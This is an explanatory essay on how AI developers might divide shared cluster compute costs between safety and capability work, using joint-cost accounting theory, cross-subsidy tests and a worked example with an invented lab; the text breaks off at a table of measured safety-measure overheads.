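# Dividing the cost of shared AI training compute between safety and capability work

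## What is shared on an AI cluster, and what makes a cost joint or common

Companies that develop large AI models do most of their work on clusters. A cluster is a large group of AI chips, often tens of thousands, connected by a fast network so that they can work on a single task or on many tasks side by side. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar processors. The usual unit of use is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip reserved for one hour. "Compute" means this computing capacity in general.

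Several teams share the cluster. Some do capability work, which makes models able to do more, and others do safety work, which makes models less likely to cause harm. Some jobs serve both purposes. The bill covers the whole cluster, so a developer must divide it to state the cost of its safety work, and the resulting figure depends on the rule it uses.

The result is usually a safety share, which is the compute attributed to safety work divided by a stated total. Outsiders want the figure to check promises, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute. Regulators would need it to enforce a minimum share for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) attributes that proposal to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

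### The work that runs on a cluster

The first stage of training a model is pretraining, in which the developer passes a very large body of text through a neural network that predicts each next token (a short word or part of a word). After each batch of text, software adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. The resulting base model has broad knowledge and can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions.

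Post-training then changes how the base model behaves. The developer keeps adjusting the same weights, now using sample conversations, ratings of the model's answers, and tasks whose results a program can check. This stage can make the model better at writing code and also teach it to refuse requests for help with a weapon.

Research experiments are runs meant to find something out, such as whether a new training method works at small scale before anyone pays to use it at large scale. In evaluation runs, the model answers test questions or attempts tasks without any change to its weights, and people or software score the results. Developers also run finished models for customers, which is called inference.

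Knowing whether a job is training or inference does not establish whether it is for safety or capability work. Gan cites research showing that a cloud provider can distinguish training from inference, and adds that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder.

Most research and development (R&D) compute goes to work other than final training runs, meaning the pretraining and post-training of released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that these runs took up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The estimated shares were 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had to publish accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The rest went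 to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and other R&D work.

These are estimates, and the method shows where they could be wrong. The companies' accounts give total R&D compute spending. For the final runs, Denain and Wu started from the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that each model's training took, and converted it:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600)

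They then multiplied by a price of roughly $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The estimate depends heavily on utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. On chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, a run of 10^24 operations needs about 1.1 million GPU-hours at 25 percent utilisation and about 2.8 million at 10 percent. A single model can also change the result. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train, and leaving the whole Hailuo family out of the final runs lowers MiniMax's figure from 22.6 percent to about 12 percent.

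Denain and Wu measured spending, but a share of compute depends on the unit used to measure it. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so they make up a larger share of GPU-hours than of operations performed (FLOP). A safety team that runs many small experiments would therefore have a larger share in GPU-hours than in FLOP.

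More recent figures split compute only into R&D and inference. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which puts R&D at about 60 percent of the total. It based these estimates on press reports and called them somewhat speculative. For OpenAI, Gan quotes estimates that R&D took about three quarters of compute in 2024 and about half in 2025. Because R&D's share can change this much in a year, total compute is a poor base for long-run comparisons. If safety compute had stayed at the same fraction of OpenAI's R&D compute, its fraction of all compute would still have dropped by a third.

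### "A single, fungible pool"

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since published accounts of its own. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, 2026, is the document that a US company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. In the filing, Anthropic calls its computing capacity "a single, fungible pool", a phrase that Gan quotes. Fungible means that one unit can stand in for another. Anthropic uses the pool to serve customers, do research, build new models and meet its internal needs. It also states that demand for compute has historically exceeded the available capacity, so in practice the time one team uses is unavailable to other teams.

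The pool mixes Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, spread over several cloud providers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic spent years building an "orchestration layer", software that decides which work runs on which chips. The compute is fungible partly because of this software, and only within limits. Gan notes a warning in the same filing that leased or dedicated infrastructure may suit the company's needs poorly.

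Chip-hours also differ in price. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, reports that Anthropic attributed a fall in its margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute bought at higher prices. If a safety experiment happened to run on those chips, it is not clear that safety work should bear the higher price, because the company bought the extra capacity to meet total demand, to which every team contributed. Charging every team the average price for the whole pool is reasonable, but doing so already applies a rule for dividing the cost. Outsiders could not easily check a finer rule, because Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually, as *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out.

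Company accounts normally separate cost of revenue, the cost of delivering what a company sells, from R&D. For an AI developer, compute that serves paying customers belongs to cost of revenue, and compute that trains new models belongs to R&D. Anthropic reports a combined "compute and infrastructure" expense, which was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra warns that this total includes spending beyond serving customers, so comparing it with revenue does not give a gross margin.

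The filing permits a rough split. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the half-year's compute is estimated to have served customers. Gan derives an upper bound from the financial statements: paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. Downing's headline attributes most compute to R&D, but Gan notes that the remainder, at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026, also includes free users and Anthropic's own use of its models, so the R&D share could be lower. Safety work is part of this remainder, but the bound can't be used to estimate its share.

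The way compute expense is divided can greatly change how much revenue is left after customers' share of it, even when the chips, the bill and the customers are the same. Revenue in the half-year was $16.286 billion. Assigning the entire compute expense to customers leaves 45 percent of revenue, while assigning them 27 percent of the expense leaves 85 percent.

### The accounting terms

Cost accounting has settled definitions of "joint" and "common" costs, but writers outside the field often use the terms interchangeably.

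- A cost object is the thing whose cost someone wants to know. Here there are two: safety work and capability work.
- A direct cost is a cost that one cost object alone causes, such as the salary of a researcher who does nothing but safety research.
- A common cost is the cost of a resource that several cost objects use in separate, measurable amounts, such as a cluster running different jobs.
- A joint cost is the cost of a single process that yields several outputs at once, so that no part of the process belongs to one output alone.
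- An allocation key is the rule or measure by which a company divides a shared cost. GPU-hours, tokens and equal shares are all possible keys.

A dual-purpose run is a training or evaluation run that serves both safety and capability goals. Economists distinguish joint costs from common costs, and the cost of a dual-purpose run has to be classified case by case.

### Joint products and the railway dispute

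John Stuart Mill gave the classic account of joint products in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). His examples included mutton and wool, and the coke and gas that come from heating coal. A gasworks cannot make the gas without making the coke. The two prices together must therefore cover its costs, but the costs do not determine how much each product should contribute. Mill argued that demand determines the split. If the gas sells out while coke goes unsold, the price of coke falls and the price of gas rises until buyers take both products in the proportions the gasworks produces.

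Frank Taussig, an economist at Harvard, applied the idea to railways in *A Contribution to the Theory of Railway Rates* (1891). Most of a railway's cost is for track, stations and other plant that all the traffic shares. Taussig concluded that carrying coal and carrying cloth are joint products, that most of the expense belongs to neither one separately, and that railways charge different rates for them for the same reason that gas and coke have different prices.

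Arthur Pigou of Cambridge disagreed in *Wealth and Welfare* (1912), and the two men debated the question in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* the following year. For Pigou, two outputs are joint only if producing more of one necessarily produces more of the other. Carrying another ton of coal does not make a railway carry another ton of cloth. In his view, the railway sells one service, moving weight over distance, to different customers, and it can charge them different rates because of its monopoly power. He accepted that outward and return journeys are jointly supplied, because a train that goes out must come back whether or not anyone has goods to send. Taussig replied that using a large fixed plant for services with distinct demands was enough to make the cost joint.

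Later usage has mostly followed Pigou in calling costs "joint" only when a process always yields its outputs in a fixed ratio. Let C(a, b) be the cost of producing a units of one output and b units of another. If the producer can change a while holding b constant, the cost of one more unit of the first output is C(a + 1, b) − C(a, b), which could in principle be measured. If the ratio is fixed, the producer cannot make a + 1 units of the first output with b units of the second, so the only measurable quantity is the extra cost of a bundle containing some of each. Calling every shared overhead joint would hide this difference.

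Taussig's point still holds, however. The extra cost of carrying one more ton of coal doesn't include the track, so the extra costs of all the tons may not add up to the cost of the railway. A common cost can likewise include a large fixed part, which needs an allocation key just as a joint cost does. But the producer has a record of how much each user took, which the gasworks lacks.

A shared cost is common if the producer can vary the proportions of the outputs and it is possible to meter how much of the resource each output uses. It is joint if neither is possible. If only one is possible, part of the cost is usually joint, and the task is to identify that part.

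Across the cluster as a whole, a developer can give more hours to safety and fewer to capability, and its scheduling software, which assigns chips to jobs, can record the hours each job takes. Giving one team an hour does not produce an hour for the other, and when the cluster is full, it leaves the other with one hour less. Gan builds this into a formal model with the equation x + s + i = 1, in which x, s and i are the shares of compute going to capability research, safety research and customers. Every unit goes to exactly one use, as in Pigou's railway example. The equation cannot represent an hour that serves two uses at once, so Gan has to treat safety work that also advances capability as a separate complication.

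A year-long lease on a chip is also like Pigou's return journey, because it gives the developer the quiet hours along with the busy ones and doesn't let the developer buy the busy ones alone.

### Five cases

The test can give different answers for a cluster and a single run on it, so the cases below concern particular jobs and resources.

An interpretability experiment investigates what happens inside a trained model, such as which internal patterns are active when the model gives a false answer. It normally runs as its own job, and the team can run more or fewer such jobs without changing anyone else's work. If the team's purpose is safety, the experiment's GPU-hours are direct safety hours. Their dollar cost is still a share of a common cost, because the lease covers the whole cluster. The findings may later help someone build a more capable model, but that benefit does not by itself make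 the experiment a joint process. If a developer started the experiment for both safety and capability reasons, it would be a dual-purpose run.

For a pretraining run, by contrast, the scheduler can meter the total hours exactly but cannot divide them by purpose, because the same base model becomes both a product and the subject of safety experiments. The developer cannot produce more of the model for safety researchers and less for customers. By the test, this is a joint cost, provided that safety research counts as an output. Many people would say it does not, because the developer would have trained the same model without any safety researchers. This objection is strong, but it concerns which cost objects belong in the calculation, and the test cannot settle that. A developer that wants to charge part of pretraining to safety should have to show that the run would have been different without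 the safety work.

In a mixed post-training run, the developer can vary the proportions of safety and capability data, for example by including more examples of safe refusals and fewer of good code, and can count the tokens of each kind. But every batch changes the same weights, and an example that teaches the model to follow instructions precisely may make it both more useful and easier to control. Counting the tokens that went into the run therefore does not divide its results between safety and capability. The developer can, at least in principle, measure the cost of adding safety by comparing runs with and without it, and the cost that remains after that comparison is joint.

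An evaluation suite is a collection of tests that a developer runs on a model. The cost of the suite as a whole is common, because staff can add or drop tests and meter the hours each one takes. The cost of an individual test may be joint. If a test measures how well a model finds security flaws in software, for example, the product team can use the score as a selling point and the safety team can use it as a warning. Both teams need the same run, so metering its hours would not help divide the cost between them.

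Shared storage holds training data, experiment logs and saved copies of models. The size of each team's files and the time they are kept can be measured, so storage is a common cost with an obvious allocation key, the terabyte-month. The exception is a file that every team uses. One saved copy of the base model serves the safety team and the product team equally well, so the cost of storing it is joint, though usually too small to be worth disputing.

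### The example lab

Using the same numbers for each method of dividing the cost makes the methods easier to compare. The numbers here are for an invented lab that has 100 million GPU-hours in one quarter, at $2 each, excluding all compute that serves customers.

| Use in the quarter | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-only work | 40 million | $80 million |
| Safety-only work | 5 million | $10 million |
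| One dual-purpose post-training run | 30 million | $60 million |
| Evaluations | 10 million | $20 million |
| Idle | 15 million | $30 million |
| Total | 100 million | $200 million |

The 40 million hours of capability-only work include any pretraining the lab did in the quarter, in line with the objection above. Of the 10 million hours of evaluations, 4 million went to dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming. Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could help cause serious harm, and in red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model misbehave.

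The lab's proportions are not typical. One post-training run takes 30 percent of its compute, whereas final training runs, including pretraining, took between about 10 and 23 percent of R&D compute spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. A dual-purpose run therefore takes a larger share of compute at this lab than it probably would at a real developer, and a disputed rule will change the lab's safety share more than it would change a real developer's.

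Only 45 million of the GPU-hours, those for capability-only and safety-only work, can be assigned to a single purpose from the start. The post-training run, called the example run from here on, is the hardest remaining item to divide. A run for capability alone would have taken 27 million GPU-hours and a run for safety alone 12 million, for a total of 39 million. The combined run took 30 million. The difference of 9 million GPU-hours, worth $18 million, is the joint part, because either purpose alone would have needed those hours and the combined run used them only once.

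## The argument that every division of a joint cost is arbitrary

The example run contains 9 million GPU-hours that a capability-only run and a safety-only run would each have needed, and the lab must decide how many of them to report as safety work. Arthur Thomas, an accounting scholar, argued that such questions have no correct answer. The American Accounting Association published his argument in two studies, *The Allocation Problem in Financial Accounting Theory* (1969) and *The Allocation Problem: Part Two* (1974). Eckel's *Arbitrary and Incorrigible Allocations* (1976) noted that both studies concluded that accountants should stop making such allocations. Accountants continued to make them. Young's *Cost Allocation* (1985) described the thesis as a claim that the whole activity is irrational, and referred readers to other sources for "a more balanced range of views".

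Thomas's main example was depreciation. A company buys a machine for $1,000, uses it for four years and charges part of the price to each year. One purchase provides all four years of service, so its cost is joint across the years, much as the cost of coal is joint across coke and gas. Thomas held that the same reasoning applies to every allocation in financial accounting.

### The four premises

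Any formula can divide $1,000 into four parts, so Thomas asked for a theory that justifies choosing one formula over the rest. Callen (1977), in *Financial Cost Allocations*, explains that Thomas found only one serious candidate for depreciation, the net-revenue-contributions approach. Under it, each year's charge follows the net revenue the company expects from the asset that year.

Joint inputs interact, so they have no separate contributions. The net-revenue approach requires each asset to earn its revenue independently, but few do. A delivery van and a warehouse earn money together, and the accounts contain no figure for what the van earned. Callen illustrates this with two invented projects. Project A would cost $1,000 alone and project B $500, but together they cost $1,484 and bring in more than they would apart. The second-year depreciation charge would be $367 for A alone and $215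 for B alone, a total of $582, but it is $561 for the two combined. The company started both at once, so neither is the original project, yet the division of the $561 depends on which one is treated as the original. If it is A, A bears $367 and B the remaining $194, and if it is B, B bears $215 and A $346.

Several methods meet every accepted criterion. American accounting rules required only that depreciation be "systematic and rational". Lamden, Gerboth and McRae (1975), in *Accounting for depreciable assets*, a monograph for the American accountants' institute, observed that a wide variety of methods pass this test, and that the rules gave companies no authoritative guidance for choosing among them. For the $1,000 machine, equal annual charges give $250 in the first year, while a common method with larger early charges gives $400. Both methods are systematic, and accountants can give reasons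 for both.

The choice of method can matter a great deal. Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg, in a chapter of Young's volume, describe a 1968 study by Mautz and Skousen that looked closely at six diversified companies. Mautz and Skousen could change which divisions appeared to perform best by changing only the method of dividing common costs.

Thomas's remaining premise is that no observation could show any of the methods to be wrong. If the company charges $400 in the first year, nobody can discover by inspecting the machine, its output or the company's bank account that the true charge was $250. Checking the total does not help either, because every method's charges add up to $1,000.

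### "Arbitrary" and "incorrigible"

Thomas called joint cost allocations "arbitrary" and "incorrigible", and the two words describe different faults. An allocation is arbitrary if nobody can give a conclusive reason for choosing its method over the alternatives. It is incorrigible if, in Callen's wording of Thomas's idea, no reference to "real world" phenomena could verify or refute it. Some later writers blurred this distinction, including Biddle and Steinberg, who took "incorrigible" to mean indefensible.

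A cost split can be incorrigible without being arbitrary. Suppose two companies train a model together and agree in advance to split the bill equally. The agreement gives them a conclusive reason to use equal shares, so the split is not arbitrary. It is still incorrigible, because no measurement of the run could show that one company had caused 60 percent of the cost. According to Eckel, Thomas thought incorrigibility was the more important fault. Eckel treated it as the underlying problem and arbitrariness as one form of it.

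Thomas also had a measure of how much the choice of method matters, called the range of ambiguity. It is how far the amount allocated to a given recipient can vary between methods when no conclusive reason favours any one of them. In Callen's example, project A's charge in the second year is $346 or $367, a range of $21. But Callen remarks that one could just as reasonably give each project half of the combined charge, which would put A's charge at $280.50 and widen the range to $86.50. The range therefore also depends on a judgment about which methods to allow.

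Suppose safety's share of the example run must be at least the compute it added and at most the compute a separate safety run would have needed. Safety's share can then be anywhere from 3 million to 12 million GPU-hours, leaving capability with 18 million to 27 million. Both ranges span 9 million hours, but this affects safety more because its share is smaller. Safety's highest figure is four times its lowest, compared with one and a half times for capability. The span is also nearly twice the 5 million hours of the lab's safety-only work.

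In a follow-up article, Thomas conceded that an allocation unsuitable for general purposes may still be highly useful for a specific one. He held that this did not change his conclusions about financial accounting, because companies publish their accounts for readers with many different purposes. A published safety share also has readers with many purposes, including regulators, customers, investors and job applicants.

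### Objections and replies

Eckel questioned the demand for a theory that selects one method. Eckel thought Thomas had assumed that traditional accounts make claims about market values. In Eckel's view, an allocation looks incorrigible partly because it fails as such a claim. Eckel argued that accountants could instead redefine income so that exactly one method fits. They would have to do that or stop allocating, but arbitrariness alone did not require them to stop.

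A lab could do something similar by defining safety compute as the hours it would have saved by leaving out the safety work. The only correct answer for the example run would then be 3 million hours, and a comparison run could show that a report was false. People would then dispute the definition instead, since someone else could define safety compute as the hours a safety-only run would have needed, which is 12 million. Thomas replied that he and Eckel agreed on the main points. Both thought allocation theory was "a wretched mess" that would not improve until accountants radically revised their notion of income.

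Callen attacked the premise that several methods meet every accepted criterion. He proposed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each participant's extra cost over every order in which the participants could have joined. In the second year of his example it charges $357 to A and $204 to B, roughly halfway between the disputed figures. Callen gave three axioms that he thought accountants could accept:

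- A project that interacts with nothing else keeps its own depreciation schedule.
- Two projects that do not interact with each other together receive the sum of their separate schedules.
- Projects with the same costs and revenues receive the same schedule.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all three axioms, so anyone who accepts them has a conclusive reason to use it. Callen concluded that such allocations are neither arbitrary nor incorrigible.

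Callen's argument works better against arbitrariness than against incorrigibility. Callen begins with Thomas's definition, which concerns evidence from the world, but later counts a method as corrigible if it is the only one that meets reasonable criteria. No fact about the projects could make a method fail that test. The axioms are also open to dispute. Biddle and Steinberg report that Lloyd Shapley later proposed a version of his value in which the parties need not share symmetrically. This version weights the parties by importance, but the weights come from outside the cost data, and different weights give different divisions. They add that Shapley had in mind players who can judge what a deal is worth to them, while Callen applied the rule to investment projects, which cannot. Callen conceded that without a uniquely justifiable scheme "Thomas is probably correct".

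Baumol, Koehn and Willig (1987), in *How Arbitrary Is 'Arbitrary'?*, sided with Thomas against full allocation, whose demise they called "deserved", but they kept two economic limits: what a purpose adds to the total cost and what it would cost to serve alone. The premise about interaction therefore supports a narrower conclusion. Even if safety and capability work made no separate contributions to the run, it would still be true that the run would have taken 27 million hours without the safety work. A lab may know this figure only approximately, but Berg and Weisman, writing about telephone costs, argued that a rough figure for the right quantity is better than a precise figure for the wrong one.

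In *The Costs and Benefits of Cost Allocations* (1979), Zimmerman asked why sensible firms allocate costs at all, when economists had long warned that doing so distorts decisions. One answer was that an allocation works like a tax. Head office can't see how much a manager spends on comforts such as a lavish office, but charging the manager's division a fixed share of overhead leaves less money for them. His other answer was that an allocation can stand in for a cost that is hard to observe. When a university charges its staff for part of a shared long-distance telephone line, the charge approximates the cost of the delays each caller causes for the others.

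The tax example has weaknesses. Zimmerman himself saw that a manager who is worse off may leave for another job. Stanley Baiman objected that such a tax has no connection with the existence or size of a joint cost, so it is hardly a cost allocation. Cohen and Loeb report both points in *Improving Performance Through Cost Allocation* (1987) and build a more careful model. In their model, head office cannot observe how hard division managers work or how profitable their divisions could be. When it charges the divisions for a central resource, their managers learn that the resource is scarce and have more reason to work hard. Under the model's conditions, the firm does better than if it charged nothing. However, Cohen and Loeb warn that allocating the full cost may not be optimal, and their own charging scheme does not recover the cost exactly.

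The telephone example is closer to a GPU cluster, where one team's job lengthens another team's wait. *Cost Allocation Revisited* modelled a congested computer system whose manager must choose capacity before knowing demand, and the result supported Zimmerman. Charges can also do harm. *Summary of Service Department Cost Allocation Methods and Dysfunctional Incentives* (2023), a chapter of an open textbook on cost accounting, describes a university that charges departments about $50 to use classroom projection equipment for purposes other than teaching. Using the equipment costs the university almost nothing, but it sits idle because many departments avoid the charge.

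A lab can test claims of this kind. If it bills its safety team for half of every post-training run and the team then withdraws its data from the runs, the lab can see that the charge had a bad effect. But even if the charge produced ideal behaviour, that would show only that the charge was useful, not that half of the run was safety work. Zimmerman's defence therefore helps a lab that wants to steer its own teams more than it helps an outsider who wants to know how much the lab did for safety.

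Writers on cost allocation also expect allocations to serve several aims, but Thomas (1982), in *Goals for Joint-Cost Allocation*, argued that some of the goals they recommend are incompatible. Theodore Groves proved a conflict of this sort in Young's volume. When a firm provides a shared service such as computing without knowing how much its divisions really need, no method can at once divide the full cost exactly, lead the divisions to report their true needs, and ensure that the firm provides the right amount. A lab therefore cannot assume that a rule that gets its teams to use the cluster well will also produce a figure fit for publication.

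Biddle and Steinberg thought Thomas had drawn too strong a conclusion from such conflicts. No single method suits every decision, but a person may still have good reasons for choosing one, and managers can use different allocations for different decisions. This is a fair answer for internal accounts but a weaker one for a published percentage, because readers will use the same figure for different purposes.

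Others accepted much of the criticism but looked for ways to keep allocating joint costs. Grinyer and Kouhy (1993), in *Matching and incorrigibility*, called the problem long-standing and unresolved, and proposed gradual changes within existing accounting principles. Young and colleagues, writing about water projects, cited Thomas's conclusion and observed that in practice someone must usually divide the costs anyway. In *Cost Allocation*, Young suggested testing a principle of fairness by asking whether parties with different interests would voluntarily agree to apply it. Such agreement gives the parties a reason to use the same split, though it does not make that split true.

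### What was this run for?

The premises apply to the example run with little change. No accepted theory of safety spending determines how to divide the cost. Safety and capability data interact, because both change the same weights. The cost could reasonably be divided by tokens, in equal shares, or by the extra cost of each kind of work. Once training ends, no number in the weights or the scheduler's log could be used to show that any of these splits is wrong.

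People who want to divide the cost of a run like this usually ask what it was for, which can mean at least four things. Suppose the lab's planning memo lists a better coding model and a safer model as equal goals, and the product team submitted the job. During the run, the model's success rate on a set of coding tasks rises from 40 to 60 percent, and the share of harmful requests it complies with falls from 30 to 5 percent.

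| Meaning of the question | Evidence | GPU-hours for safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the lab intend? | The memo names two equal goals | 15 million | $30 million |
| What did the run achieve? | 25 of the 45 points of improvement are in safety | 16.7 million | $33 million |
| What would the lab have done otherwise? | Without safety, the run would have taken 3 million fewer hours | 3 million | $6 million |
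| Who asked for it? | The product team submitted the job | None | None |

Equally important goals can need different amounts of compute, so the split need not follow from intention, though intention seems the natural meaning. The 15 million hours in the table are more than the 12 million that a run for safety alone would have needed. Intentions also differ within a company. The executive who approved the run may have thought of safety only as a condition for releasing the product, in which case its share would be zero. Staff who know that the memo will decide the split also have a reason to word it to get the split they want.

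Measuring the effects avoids the problem of motives, but gains in coding and safety have no common unit. The table adds percentage points, and it could equally well compare the fractions of failures removed. The run eliminated a third of the coding failures and five sixths of the harmful answers. Dividing the hours in that proportion assigns 21.4 million to safety, using the same test results.

A comparison run could refute a claim about what the lab would otherwise have done. That run would take another 27 million GPU-hours, so in practice the lab would estimate the saving from smaller runs, whose results may not scale up reliably. The saving also depends on which work the lab would have left out. The shared run would have been 3 million hours shorter without safety work and 18 million shorter without capability work, and neither figure includes any of the 9 million joint hours.

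The name on the job request is the easiest evidence to check, but also the easiest to change. If the lab moved its post-training staff into the safety division, the same run on the same data would count as 30 million hours of safety work.

All four figures can be accurate answers to the questions beside them, so the lab has to judge which question its readers are asking. The 3 million hours is a sensible figure for readers who want to know how much extra compute the lab used because it cared about safety, and the 12 million hours of a safety-only run is sensible for those who want to know how much compute it would take to reproduce the safety work elsewhere. Each of these purposes gives a reason to choose a particular method, which Thomas found missing in general-purpose accounts. A percentage reported without a purpose gives no such reason, and a developer that chooses the method privately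 has an interest in choosing the one that gives the larger number.

### Compute outside the argument

Thomas's thesis is about joint costs, so it doesn't apply to the example lab's single-purpose jobs. If the lab reported 8 million hours of safety-only work instead of 5 million, an auditor with access to the scheduler's log could show that the figure was wrong. People may still disagree about whether a particular experiment counts as safety research, but that disagreement is about how to classify a whole job and doesn't require dividing its cost.

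The same is true of a red-teaming exercise that only the safety team uses, even if the lab records its hours as evaluations. A lab that records its jobs in more detail has less compute to divide by judgment.

Dollar figures are more open to this objection than hours because, if a lab owns its chips, the cost of a GPU-hour includes depreciation, the allocation that Thomas originally criticised. For the $1,000 machine, the first-year charge was $250 or $400 depending on the method, and a lab's accountants face the same choice for a chip. If all jobs in a quarter run on identical chips, the choice does not affect the safety share, because every job bears the same price per hour. It does affect the share if safety work runs mostly on old chips and capability work on new ones. A method with larger charges in the early years makes the new chips more expensive relative to the old, so the safety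 share in dollars falls even though no job has moved.

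## Incremental cost and stand-alone cost as limits

Baumol, Koehn and Willig rejected the full allocation of joint costs, but the two limits they kept still rule out many of the figures that a lab might report. The lower limit is incremental cost, which is what a purpose adds to total cost when the lab already serves the others. The upper limit is stand-alone cost, which is what the lab would pay to serve that purpose by itself. For a run that serves both safety and capability, the limits are:

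C(both) − C(capability) ≤ safety's charge ≤ C(safety)

C(both) is the cost of the combined run, and C(capability) and C(safety) are the costs of a run for capability alone and a run for safety alone. Safety's charge is the part of C(both) that the lab assigns to safety, whether or not money moves between teams.

In the example run, the lower limit on safety's share is 30 − 27 = 3 million GPU-hours ($6 million), and the upper limit is 12 million ($24 million). An equal split assigns safety 15 million hours, which exceeds the upper limit by 3 million. The two splits based on the run's test results exceed it by more, assigning safety 16.7 million and 21.4 million hours. Assigning the whole run to the product team because it submitted the job puts safety's share below the lower limit, since safety is charged for none of the 3 million hours it added.

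### From dams to cross-subsidies

Young traces the limits to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government created in the 1930s and whose dams served navigation, flood control and electric power. Its founding act required it to divide the cost among these purposes. Ransmeier, who studied its methods in 1942, proposed that no purpose should bear more than the cost of developing it at a site of its own, and that no group of purposes should bear more than a project for that group alone would cost. Young's figures give these limits, in millions of dollars:

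| Purpose | Incremental cost | Stand-alone cost |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 45.2 | 163.5 |
| Flood control | 33.8 | 140.8 |
| Power | 111.0 | 250.1 |

The whole system cost $412.6 million, so equal shares would be $137.5 million each, which is within all three ranges. Equal shares are not always wrong, but they fail for the example run because safety alone would have cost so much less than capability alone.

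The economist Gerald Faulhaber turned the limits into a test for cross-subsidy in a 1975 article. A cross-subsidy arises when a company uses income from one product to cover part of the cost of another. Sidak explains the test in *Maximizing the U.S. Postal Service's Profits from Competitive Products* with two overlapping circles, one for each product. Each whole circle is a product's stand-alone cost, the overlap is the shared cost, and the rest of each circle is that product's incremental cost. In the example run, the capability-only part is 18 million GPU-hours, the overlap is 9 million, and the safety-only part is 3 million.

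The economist John Panzar described the incremental cost test in his 1997 testimony for the US Postal Service, *Direct Testimony of John C. Panzar*. Under this test, the revenue from any service, or any group of services, must at least equal the additional cost of providing it. A service that falls short receives a subsidy. The stand-alone test identifies the sources of subsidy. *Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*, by the Australian competition regulator (ACCC), explains that a service whose revenue exceeds its stand-alone cost is a source of subsidy.

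When the charges add up to the total cost, one side's charge stays within its stand-alone cost exactly when the other side's charge covers its incremental cost. In the example run, the two charges total 30 million hours. If safety is charged at most its stand-alone cost of 12 million, capability must be charged at least 30 − 12 = 18 million, which is its incremental cost. The equal split charges each side 15 million hours, which is 3 million too much for safety and 3 million too little for capability.

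Panzar gives a similar example. A monopoly builds a facility for a basic service, then spends E more on equipment for an enhanced service. Customers of the enhanced service pay only the cost of each extra unit, so customers of the basic service must cover E. Basic customers therefore pay E more than their service would cost alone, and enhanced customers pay E less than their service adds to the total cost.

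If the lab leaves part of the cost undivided, checking one purpose's charge against both limits no longer checks the other's. Suppose the lab charges 10 million hours to safety and 15 million to capability, and reports the other 5 million as general overhead. Safety's charge is within its limits, but capability's is 3 million hours below its minimum. A lab that reports overhead separately therefore has to check both limits for each purpose. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Subsidy-Free Pricing* applies a similar condition to prices, stating that overpayment by some customers implies underpayment by others if the supplier earns only normal profits.

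Young gives different reasons for the two limits. The upper limit rests on self-interest, since nobody would willingly join a shared project and pay more than the cost of going alone. The lower limit rests on fairness to the other users. Self-interest is a weak reason inside a single company, where the safety team usually cannot leave and rent its own cluster. A better reason for the upper limit in a published figure is that a charge above 12 million hours would credit the lab with more safety compute than the same safety work would have used by itself.

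### More than two purposes

If a lab divides a run among more than two purposes, or divides safety into several projects, the limits must hold for every group of purposes as well as for each purpose alone. Suppose the safety part of the example run consists of training in refusals and training in honesty. Leaving out either one would save 1 million GPU-hours, but leaving out both would save 3 million, because they share some preparation. Charging 1 million hours to each covers what each adds, but the total charge of 2 million is less than the 3 million they add together, so capability is subsidising safety.

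Checking groups of purposes is easy to forget, and the number of groups roughly doubles with each added purpose. In *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*, Faulhaber (2005) wrote that people had often misunderstood and misapplied the tests in the thirty years since the original article.

With two purposes, some charge satisfies both limits whenever the combined run uses no more compute than two separate runs. The width of the range between the limits equals the compute saved by combining the runs, which is 9 million hours in the example. If safety and capability training had interfered with each other and the combined run had taken 41 million hours, safety's lower limit would be 14 million and its upper limit 12 million. No charge could meet both limits, and the lab would have used less compute by training separately.

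With three purposes, there may be no acceptable division even when combining them saves money. In an example from Young, each purpose costs 6 alone, any two cost 7 together, and all three cost 11. Each pair can be charged at most its stand-alone cost of 7. Adding the three pairs' charges counts each purpose twice, so the total charge can be at most 21 ÷ 2 = 10.5, which does not cover the cost of 11. Game theorists call the set of divisions that satisfy all the limits the core, which is empty here.

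### Measured overheads

Developers and researchers have published how much extra compute some safety measures use. These measures include a monitoring system described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and a training-data filter that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built and tested in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives compute figures for two generations of safety classifiers, which are programs that check a model's conversations for dangerous content.

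| Safety measure | Basis of comparison | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of models that use tools (OpenAI) | The inference compute that the system monitors | Roughly 20% |
| Filtering of biology text from training data (O'Brien and colleagues) | FLOP in training the model | 0.83% |
| The same filter | GPU-hours in training the model | About 18% |
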